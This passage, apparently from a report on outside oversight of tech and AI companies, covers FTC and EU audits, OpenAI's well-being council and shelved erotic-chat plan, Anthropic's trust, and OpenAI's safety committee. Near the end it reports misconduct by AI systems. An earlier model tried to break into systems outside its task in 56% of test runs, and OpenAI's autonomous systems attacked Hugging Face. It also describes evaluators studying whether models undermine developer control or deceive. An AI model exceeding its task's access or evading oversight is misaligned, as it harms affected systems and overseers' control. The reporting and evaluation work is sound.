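### Reviews that the law requires

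Regulators can avoid part of this problem by making outside review compulsory, so the company can't protect itself by not asking for it. Facebook's experience with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, shows that the effectiveness of compulsory review also depends on how the reviewer works.

In 2012 the FTC ordered Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments and reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During that period, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of users.

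The FTC's 2019 order, which came with a $5 billion penalty, was stricter. The assessor must gather and test its own evidence and can't rely primarily on what managers say. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove it. The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of Facebook's directors, and Zuckerberg must personally certify the company's compliance.

The new assessor was more critical. In May 2023 the FTC said that the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC proposed to stop Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also proposed to bar Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied fully, which would have given an outsider something close to a veto over those products. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged the FTC in court.

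The European Union's Digital Services Act applies similar ideas to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to its data and premises. If the auditor finds a problem, it recommends a remedy. The platform then has a month to adopt a report in which it explains what it will do or justifies refusing. It must publish both the audit and its reply, though it can remove confidential material.

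An auditor's overall opinion is not very informative, because failing a single obligation, even a minor one, makes it negative. Platforms also choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement similar to the one with PwC. The Act limits this conflict of interest by barring fees that depend on the result and requiring platforms to change auditors after ten years.

The Act also lets users take disputes about posts and accounts to certified outside bodies. Platforms must cooperate in good faith but don't have to carry out the bodies' decisions. The European Commission counted more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and the bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, which the Oversight Board's trust helped to fund, reported overturning the platform's decision in over three quarters of its first 1,500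 or so rulings, but it issued some of those by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed post.

These figures show how often the outside bodies disagreed with platforms, not how often platforms carried out the bodies' decisions. The Act requires platforms to report the share they carry out.

| Reviewer | Access | What the public sees | What happens if the company resists |
|---|---|---|---|
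| Voluntary safety council | What the company chooses to show | What the company and its terms allow | Bad publicity, if anyone finds out |
| Assessor under the FTC's 2019 order | Evidence the assessor gathers and tests itself | Nothing automatically | The FTC can go to court for penalties if the company breaks the order |
| Auditor under the Digital Services Act | Relevant data and premises | The audit and the company's reply, with some removals | The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue |
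| Dispute body under the Digital Services Act | The disputed post, if the platform supplies it | Figures on disputes and outcomes | The platform can reject the decision, but must cooperate in good faith |
| Auditor under Meta's 2026 settlement | Relevant data, systems, records and staff, except legally privileged material | Summaries of the findings | The states can ask a court to enforce the settlement |

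Most of Meta's obligations under the settlement last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), which is also the source for the details about the auditor.

None of these reviewers can order a company to change its product. They matter because someone with the power to punish the company may read their findings, as with the committees that monitor drug trials. Meta's maximum European fine, based on its 2025 revenue, would be about $12 billion, roughly what it guaranteed the US states over ten years. Actual fines have been far smaller. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter) for misleading blue check marks and for failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data.

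### When investors and advertisers have acted

Investors and advertisers can punish a company much faster than a court can, but they have seldom done so because of advisers' warnings. One of the clearest cases involved Apple, which had no safety council. In January 2018 the investment firm Jana Partners and the California teachers' pension fund, which together held about $2 billion of Apple shares, wrote the company an open letter about children's use of iPhones. They had worked with academic experts, including Michael Rich, a paediatrician who later joined Snap's board. They asked for better parental controls and a committee of child development specialists.

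Five months later Apple announced Screen Time, which lets parents limit how long their children use apps. The investors probably deserve some credit, but Apple had said in response to their letter that it was already planning new features, and Google announced similar tools a month before Apple did. Screen Time also cost Apple little revenue, because the company earns most of its money from selling devices and comparatively little from the hours people spend on them.

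Advertisers applied stronger pressure in July 2020, when more than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech. The organisers included Steyer's Common Sense Media. That month, civil rights auditors commissioned by Facebook also published a severe report on the company. The organisers and the auditors both wanted a senior executive for civil rights, and Facebook created the post and filled it in January 2021. It made smaller changes to its rules on hate speech but kept its basic approach to political posts. Its third-quarter revenue rose 22% from a year earlier. Facebook had millions of small advertisers, and the 100 biggest brands provided only about 6% of its advertising income.

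Even a large loss of advertising may not change a company's decisions. Musk said in July 2023 that Twitter's advertising revenue had fallen by about half, yet he didn't bring back the safety council or the old rules. A year later, his company sued a group of advertisers, accusing them of an illegal boycott.

Shareholders have even less power over Meta, because Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes. He could have outvoted all the other investors even if they had agreed with the experts about the filters. Sam Altman has no such majority at OpenAI, where investors pressured the company over its plan for erotic chats.

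## OpenAI's well-being council and the plan for erotic chats

In January 2026 OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed its plan to let adults have erotic chats with ChatGPT. By the end of March OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely. Few advisory councils have seen such a prominent product decision match their advice, but the council's objection probably wasn't the main cause. OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after the objection, and by the time it stopped, it had many other reasons to do so from investors, staff and its own tests.

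### The council's members and terms

OpenAI launched the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI with eight members on 14 October 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists them.

| Member | Workplace or background at launch | On OpenAI's page in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard | Yes |
| Mathilde Cerioli | everyone.AI, a non-profit concerned with children and AI | Yes |
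| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech | Yes |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College | Yes |
| Sara Johansen | Stanford | No |
| David Mohr | Northwestern University | Yes |
| Andrew Przybylski | University of Oxford | No |
| Robert Ross | Paediatrician and former head of a health foundation | Yes |

OpenAI gave no reason on the page for the two missing names. People leave councils for many ordinary reasons, so the change isn't evidence of a dispute.

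According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members advise on ChatGPT and the video app Sora, ask questions, and help define what healthy use of AI looks like at every age. Six weeks earlier, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described a broader role, in which the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions. Both times, OpenAI said it would remain responsible for the decisions. So the council, unlike the company's Safety and Security Committee, can't hold back a release.

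The council followed a lawsuit and a federal inquiry. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. In September the FTC opened an inquiry into several companies' chatbots. The lawsuit is the more likely trigger, because OpenAI publicly described the council on 2 September, about a week after the parents sued and before the inquiry began. Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* links the council to the inquiry. OpenAI says it had started bringing the experts together earlier in the year, which may be true, but it didn't publicise this until after the lawsuit.

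OpenAI did not mention pay or confidentiality when it launched the council. It promised to keep "sharing what comes out of this work", but not to answer the members' advice. De Choudhury disclosed her seat on the council as a conflict of interest in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on the risks of relationships with AI companions. The disclosure doesn't mention payment, and careful researchers disclose unpaid roles too, so it is unclear whether the seat is paid.

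OpenAI also gives money to some members' employers. In March 2025 it launched a $50 million programme of research grants, computing and software access for 15 institutions (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They include Harvard, Oxford and Boston Children's Hospital, where Bickham and Przybylski worked. This tie is fairly weak, because the programme began seven months before the council and an equal share would be about $3.3 million, which is very little for Harvard or Oxford. It would matter more if much of the money went to a member's own laboratory, but there is no public sign that it did.

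### From announcement to indefinite hold

OpenAI had been considering erotica since at least May 2024, when it wrote in a document on how its models should behave that it was exploring whether to allow such material "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, said this did not mean OpenAI was trying to create "AI porn" (Michigan Public, 2024).

On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced its council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults". He said OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now safely relax its restrictions (quoted in Tangermann, *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*). The launch was due in December.

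Altman had not warned his employees about the announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Council members had met OpenAI's teams in person only the week before, so the company could easily have asked for their views. There is no public evidence that it did, and if the staff didn't know, the advisers probably didn't either.

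Altman soon had to defend the plan. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the feature to R-rated films, which are restricted by age, Fortune (2025) reported. This is a reasonable defense of erotic writing, which adults can already buy in bookshops, but a weaker response to the council's later worry that people would become attached to a chatbot that replies to them.

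By January 2026, OpenAI had missed the December date and was aiming for the first quarter of the year. It briefed the council on its progress that month, and every member objected. They warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

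OpenAI had already told the council members that it intended to go ahead. They could still have influenced the details, and OpenAI decided to allow only erotic text at first, not images, voice or video. But no public account connects that limit to the council.

Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy work and had raised concerns about the plan. According to TechRadar, OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false". Whatever the reason, an employee who objects to a chief executive's plan risks much more than an outside adviser employed by a university.

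At the start of March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. In the middle of the month, the Journal revealed the council's objection and reported that OpenAI still hoped to launch in about a month. OpenAI told the newspaper that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time.

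On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The company said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

OpenAI does not seem to have revived the plan since. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the plan still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. OpenAI never said it had given up the idea, so the council got a long delay rather than a ban.

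### Why OpenAI stopped

Most of what is known about OpenAI's reasons comes from the Financial Times report, as retold in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. The table lists the pressures on the company besides the council.

| Pressure | What happened | Does it explain why OpenAI stopped in late March? |
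|---|---|---|
| Age checks | OpenAI's software at one point took about 12% of minors for adults | It explains the delays better than the end |
| Training | Models trained to avoid sexual content were hard to retrain, and some of their output described illegal acts | It explains the delays better than the end |
| Staff | Some doubted that the feature served OpenAI's mission, and a senior employee left over it | Partly |
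| Investors | Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for "relatively small upside" | Possibly, but it is unclear when they objected |
| Lawsuits | At least eight blamed ChatGPT for users' deaths | Partly; that week OpenAI disclosed them to investors as a top business risk |
| Retreat from side projects | OpenAI shut down Sora | Yes, it happened the same week |

The age checks were a serious problem. OpenAI's software predicts a user's age from signals such as language, activity and chat topics. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so with an error rate of 12%, the software would treat roughly 12 million of them as adults. Even if only a small proportion of them asked for erotica, that would be a large number of children. OpenAI said that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

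OpenAI could reduce this error by treating more borderline users as teenagers, but it would also restrict more adults by mistake. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so roughly 800 million were adults. If a stricter setting misclassified 5% of them, 40 million adults would have to prove their age or use the teenage version.

OpenAI could instead have asked everyone who wanted erotic chats for identity documents. That would have kept out most minors, but many adults would presumably have refused to link their passports to their sexual fantasies. The age problem was therefore partly commercial, because making the feature safer for children would have made it less popular with adults.

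Investors seem to have doubted that erotic chats were worth the trouble. A rival, xAI, had just gone through a scandal after its chatbot Grok generated fake nude images of real people, including children. OpenAI also wanted to concentrate on products such as coding assistants and drop what it called "side quests".

This last reason fits the timing best. In mid-March OpenAI still expected to launch within about a month, despite the unreliable age checks, training difficulties and the council's objection. Less than two weeks later it had shelved the feature and closed Sora. Nobody has reported that the council objected to Sora. A company clearing out its side projects would quite likely have dropped erotic chats even with its advisers' approval.

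The Next Web and Engadget both summarized the Financial Times report, but they give the council different amounts of credit. The Next Web's headline lists advisers alongside staff and investors, while Engadget names only investors and employees as sources of the company's concern.

### How much credit the council deserves

The council failed to influence two earlier decisions. Altman announced the plan with no sign that he had consulted its members, and in January OpenAI continued with the plan after all of them had objected.

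The council has a better claim to have influenced the hold in March. Its advice came about two months earlier, and OpenAI's decision moved towards that advice. It is less clear whether the hold cost OpenAI much money. According to the Journal, Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, but some investors thought there was little to gain. If the investors were right, OpenAI gave up little income and avoided the work of making the feature safe.

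The strongest evidence that the council influenced OpenAI is the reason the company gave for waiting. OpenAI said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and wanted to study emotional attachment, which was the council members' main worry. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, had treated a similar lack of data on cosmetic surgery filters as a reason to allow them.

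But OpenAI's employees had the same worry. The senior employee who left told the Financial Times that AI "shouldn't replace your friends or your family". A company that doesn't want to discuss its investors' concerns also has an obvious reason to talk about research instead.

In January the objection was private, so *p*, the chance of discovery in the first section's model, was below 1, and OpenAI continued with the plan. In mid-March the Journal published the objection, which raised *p* to 1. But the investors' doubts and the retreat from side projects suggest that *c*, the cost of following the advice, was falling at about the same time. Either could have been enough to change the decision, so we can't tell from the outcome which one did.

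The publicity may well have had some effect. At Axon, too, the chief executive ignored a private vote against his Taser drone and backed down only after a public row. But Axon didn't have as many other reasons to stop as OpenAI did.

The council could also have influenced OpenAI by increasing its legal risk. If OpenAI had launched erotic chats and a teenager had then died, the family's lawyers would have wanted to tell the jury about the "sexy suicide coach" warning. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits over deaths, so its lawyers must have understood this risk. There is no evidence that they raised it with Altman, but the risk would have given OpenAI a reason to take the warning seriously even if nobody there agreed with it.

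The council probably made OpenAI somewhat more likely to stop, but OpenAI would probably have stopped without it. Someone who knew when the executives made the decision and what they discussed could be much more confident. Documents showing this might eventually come out in the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health. A court has joined a number of these cases into a single proceeding in California, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

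### Alerts, distressed users and teenagers

OpenAI credits the council and other outside experts with several smaller changes. The other experts include the Global Physician Network, more than 250 doctors who have practised in 60 countries. By September 2025, more than 90 of them had contributed to OpenAI's research on how its models should behave in conversations about mental health.

| Change | Did the advice come first? | Did the decision move towards it? | Did it cost OpenAI much? | Other likely causes |
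|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of alerts to parents, September 2025 | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | No | None obvious for the wording |
| Better responses to users in distress, October 2025 | Yes | Probably | Some research and testing | Lawsuits and press reports of harm |
| Trusted contact, May 2026 | For the design, apparently | Unknown | Probably not | OpenAI already had the idea in August 2025 |
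| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps some use by teenagers | Lawsuits and the FTC inquiry |

Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert when ChatGPT detects that the child may be in acute distress. Before releasing the feature, OpenAI asked individual experts, who later joined the council, which parental controls to build first and how to word the alerts. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of the alerts, which were meant to feel caring and respectful.

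This is a good use of a psychologist. A parent who gets a frightening alert may angrily confront the child, who may then unlink the accounts or stop confiding in anyone. OpenAI is the only source for the claim and has not published the earlier wording. But it had little reason to ignore the advice, since it wanted the alerts to work and the experts knew more about families than its engineers did.

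In April 2026 OpenAI told European child-safety organisations that its experts were still looking at how to notify parents when a teenager is in distress, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026). Parents who link accounts receive the alerts by default and can choose to get them by call, email or text.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT recognises users' distress, calms conversations down and directs people to professional help. It said ChatGPT's responses now fell short of its standards 65–80% less often.

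OpenAI measured this figure itself, against standards it chose, and the figure doesn't show how users fared. But some outside evidence supports it. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that the new model did significantly better in conversations imitating mental health crises, according to a New York Times article that MIT Media Lab republished.

These clinicians may have changed ChatGPT more than the council has. They worked directly on the model's behaviour, and everyone involved wanted roughly the same result. OpenAI already wanted ChatGPT to handle suicidal users well and needed the clinicians only to help it do so.

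The same article describes OpenAI's slow response to an idea that would make people use ChatGPT less. In early 2025, a study by the MIT laboratory and OpenAI led to a suggestion that ChatGPT nudge people to take a break during very long sessions. OpenAI's safety researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and badly designed. The company did not act until months later, after reports that some users had been badly affected. A reminder to take a break is a mild precaution that doesn't need much proof, even if the doubts about the study were fair.

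The trusted contact feature lets an adult choose a friend or relative whom OpenAI can notify if the user seems to need support. In February 2026 OpenAI said it was working closely with experts from the council and the physician network on the feature. But OpenAI had already announced in late August 2025, before it publicly described the council, that connecting users to trusted contacts was one of four priorities. The experts may have improved the design, for instance by advising on when to send a notification, but OpenAI hasn't said what they changed.

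On 18 August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for users it identifies as 13 to 17. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) lists tighter limits on content about self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sex, more help with studying, and alerts to parents about eating disorders. ChatGPT must also not suggest to teenagers that it has personal feelings for them.

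That last rule fits the council's warning about emotional dependence, but it also fits what the families suing OpenAI say went wrong, and OpenAI has not published any advice from the council to compare it with. This change may have hurt the company's business more than the others, since teenagers who like an affectionate chatbot can find one elsewhere.

Elgan objects that the launch proves OpenAI can make its chatbot less harmful but chooses not to for adults. The objection has some merit, because adults can become dependent on a chatbot too. But adults have a better claim than minors to decide for themselves, and some of the limits would annoy people who have good reasons to discuss violence or sex.

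### Common Sense Media as partner and critic

Common Sense Media, the non-profit that left Facebook's first safety board, is a political partner of OpenAI and one of its harshest critics. The two have been working on a proposed US law, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI told the European organisations in April that the act would require AI companies to work out which users are minors, assess the risks to them every year, offer parental controls and have a plan for crises. An independent auditor would also check each company's child safety every year, and the audit would go to the attorney general.

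Such a law would give outsiders a power that OpenAI's council lacks, because OpenAI could not decline the audit. OpenAI may also prefer a law it helped write to one its opponents wrote. It told the European organisations that some earlier proposals had been too narrow.

The partnership doesn't seem to have made Common Sense Media less critical of OpenAI. It had tested OpenAI's parental controls after their launch in 2025 and rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support. When ChatGPT for Teens came out, Torney and Radesky, writing for the organisation, welcomed the idea in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* but wanted evidence that it worked. They asked how quickly alerts reach parents, how often the system fails to send one, and how well OpenAI detects teenagers who log out or lie about their age. They also pointed out that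 teenagers could make the chatbot's tone warmer and more enthusiastic, which might encourage the attachment that OpenAI's rules are supposed to prevent.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media published test results that rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" and found that it failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that some of the protections OpenAI had promised did not work as described. The overall rating was worse than in 2025, but the product had not necessarily become more dangerous, because Common Sense Media was now testing a version designed for teenagers and could reasonably expect more of it.

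Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, so alarming results help its cause. But it publishes its findings under its own name, and anyone, including OpenAI, can try to repeat the tests. The public learned of the council's view of erotic chats only through a newspaper's sources.

The organisation is also at a disadvantage because it usually cannot test a product until teenagers are already using it, while the council can hear about a feature months earlier. But if OpenAI now repairs the alerts or makes the age checks harder to evade, outsiders can at least compare the changes with the criticism Common Sense Media published in October.

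## AI company bodies with more power than advisers

OpenAI's well-being council could object to erotic chats but had no power to stop them. Other bodies at AI companies can do more. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, a committee of the non-profit that controls OpenAI can halt the release of a model, and outside evaluators have started working inside both companies. The trust and the committee reveal little about how they use their power. The evaluators publish more but can't decide anything. When OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August 2026, its own written risk thresholds seem to have mattered more than any of these bodies.

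### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. In most companies of this kind, shareholders still choose the directors and can replace any who give the public purpose more weight than shareholders want. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that shareholders would not choose all of its directors.

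The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock in Anthropic, which has very little financial value but lets the Trust elect directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They have no financial stake in the company and serve one-year terms. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

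Four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board belong to the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists who held each seat on 7 October.

| Who elects the director | Directors |
|---|---|
| Holders of common stock | Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president |
| Holders of preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; one seat empty since May |

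The empty seat left the Trust's directors with three votes out of six, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If the Trust's directors had opposed the other three, Amodei would have won. The trustees could have given their directors a majority by filling the seat, but after about five months they had not.

Accounts of the Trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its October filing for a stock market listing, denies that the trustees have any authority over daily management or strategy. Both could be right. Anthropic must warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently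 capable model, and loops presumes that the Trust could then try to block them through its directors. The trustees would have to persuade or replace those directors to stop an ordinary product launch.

Directors can also fire the chief executive, which in principle gives whoever appoints them power over all the company's decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Anthropic's directors would probably need a lot of staff support to make a similar dismissal last.

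Shareholders can override the Trust too. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust's designers described a "failsafe" that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers. The required supermajority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that the stockholders don't need the trustees' consent, so the size of the supermajority matters. If it were 90%, overriding the Trust would be very hard, but at 60% the founders and a few large investors might manage it.

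The planned listing would change who can do this. The seven co-founders would have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares Anthropic sold to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust would be well protected from outside investors but less protected from the people whose decisions it might most need to check. The founders would need employees' support, which is a partial safeguard, but many employees presumably own shares and would lose money if the Trust held back a profitable model.

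There are good reasons to limit investors' power over the board. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the new pressure for profit that a stock market listing will bring. Investors who can't elect a majority of directors can't easily punish the board for delaying a product.

Outsiders still struggle to judge the arrangement. By 7 October Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs the Trust or a separate voting agreement that may limit which directors the Trust can choose, though loops thought the listing might lead to their publication. Yoshino and Lemos, the two Oversight Board members who have written about AI companies, called the Trust innovative but complained in July of its "near-total opacity".

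The Trust's publicly known decisions are its board appointments. Two of its directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. There is no public evidence that the Trust or its directors have changed a decision about a model. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

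Anthropic also has ordinary advisory councils. In 2025 it set up three, on the economic effects of AI, national security and higher education. None of them can appoint directors or hold back a model. The Trust also advises the board and management, who have more reason to listen because its members will choose the next directors.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

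The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021. He will attend meetings of OpenAI's board but will not have a vote. The Foundation describes him as willing to challenge the industry's assumptions. He also advises the US government body that tests advanced models, but will not take part in its model evaluations or any of its work that concerns OpenAI.

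The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened OpenAI's safety committee in October 2025 as part of the terms for letting the company restructure. Under those terms, the committee can require new safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair is a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board but only an observer on the company's board. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' gains.

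These powers are stronger than those the Oversight Board has over Meta's products, and state officials have a legal interest in whether OpenAI respects them. But the Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. If a delay lowers the company's value, the Foundation has less money for its charitable work, so the committee isn't entirely free of the financial pressure it is supposed to resist.

The committee gets much of its information from management, which briefs it on safety tests before major releases. It doesn't normally publish its decisions. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. The committee's influence is very hard to measure because outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped any models or approved them all.

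### The Astra slowdown

OpenAI's delay of Astra in 2026 is a rare public test. In early August, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, and that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

"Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out which abilities count as dangerous and what the company must do about them. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Models at this level need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached this level and announced that the new safeguards were good enough for release.

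In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's other defences would have to catch the rest, about one attempt in 12. In a separate test based on a real incident, the earlier model tried to break into systems outside its task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

OpenAI probably gave something up by delaying a flagship product for weeks in a very competitive market and holding back some large training runs. The decision followed a rule already set out in the 2023 framework, much as a drug trial follows stopping rules set in advance.

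Another obvious cause was that OpenAI's autonomous systems had recently attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, to improve security. That pause came more from the incident than from the framework. Even a company with no written thresholds would have hesitated to release a model that was much better at hacking straight after such an embarrassment.

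The government seems to have played a smaller part. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, which suggests that OpenAI decided first. But officials were working on a process for evaluating models before release and had briefed companies on it that week, so OpenAI may have expected questions. A California law passed in 2025 also requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would matter more to OpenAI than the fine, which it could easily pay.

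OpenAI did not mention the Safety and Security Committee in its September account, and neither did Axios. The committee may have reviewed the decision, or even demanded it. Managers may also have acted early because they knew the committee could stop the release. Any of this could have happened without becoming public.

The written thresholds are the best-supported explanation for the slowdown, and the Hugging Face attack probably made OpenAI apply them more strictly. This is encouraging, but a company that writes its own thresholds can also weaken them. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Axios reported that Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer stopped while others with weaker protections continued. That may be true, but the reversal shows how much it matters whether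 anyone outside management can block such a change.

### What evaluators can do inside OpenAI

External organisations used to test AI models mostly from outside the company, shortly before release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) argues that many risks now depend on how companies train and use models internally, which such tests can't show. OpenAI's pilot programme, announced on 16 November, gives four organisations some access to this internal work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of their assignments.

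| Evaluator | What it examines | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Not specified in the assignment Mowshowitz quotes |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | One report, covering released models only |
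| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The first three are checking OpenAI's safety work. Goodfire's job is closer to helping with that work, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. This help isn't oversight, though it may still make models safer, as OpenAI's clinicians did when they improved ChatGPT's responses to distressed users.

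Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' written reasoning and many records of past tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant their requests for more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

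Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). NPR reported that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the team, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A worried employee could therefore point Apollo towards a problem, but OpenAI would probably know.

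The September open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, offers a standard for judging these terms.

| What the signatories asked for | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models and records; Transluce says this is not "employee-level" |
| Candid one-on-one talks with relevant staff | Talks with staff OpenAI has approved, in Apollo's case |
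| Direct contact with the company's board | Transluce can raise concerns with the Safety and Security Committee, which will get its full findings |
| Temporary redactions, on narrow grounds | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information; Transluce can publish nothing on internal models |
| No payment that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI |

The direct line to the committee may be the most useful item in the table, because the committee is the only body that can halt a release, and the line gives it a source of information other than management. Transluce must first raise a dispute with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to executives and the committee.

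The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging restriction, because readers of Transluce's report will learn nothing specific about those models. An AI company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released, and OpenAI wrote that the risk of a model acting without authorisation applies to internal use too.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible if the problem is a security flaw that someone could exploit. If the evaluators' report then describes both the original problem and the repair, it would be some of the clearest evidence yet of outsiders changing a company's decision. If it describes only the repaired system, readers won't be able to tell what the evaluators achieved.

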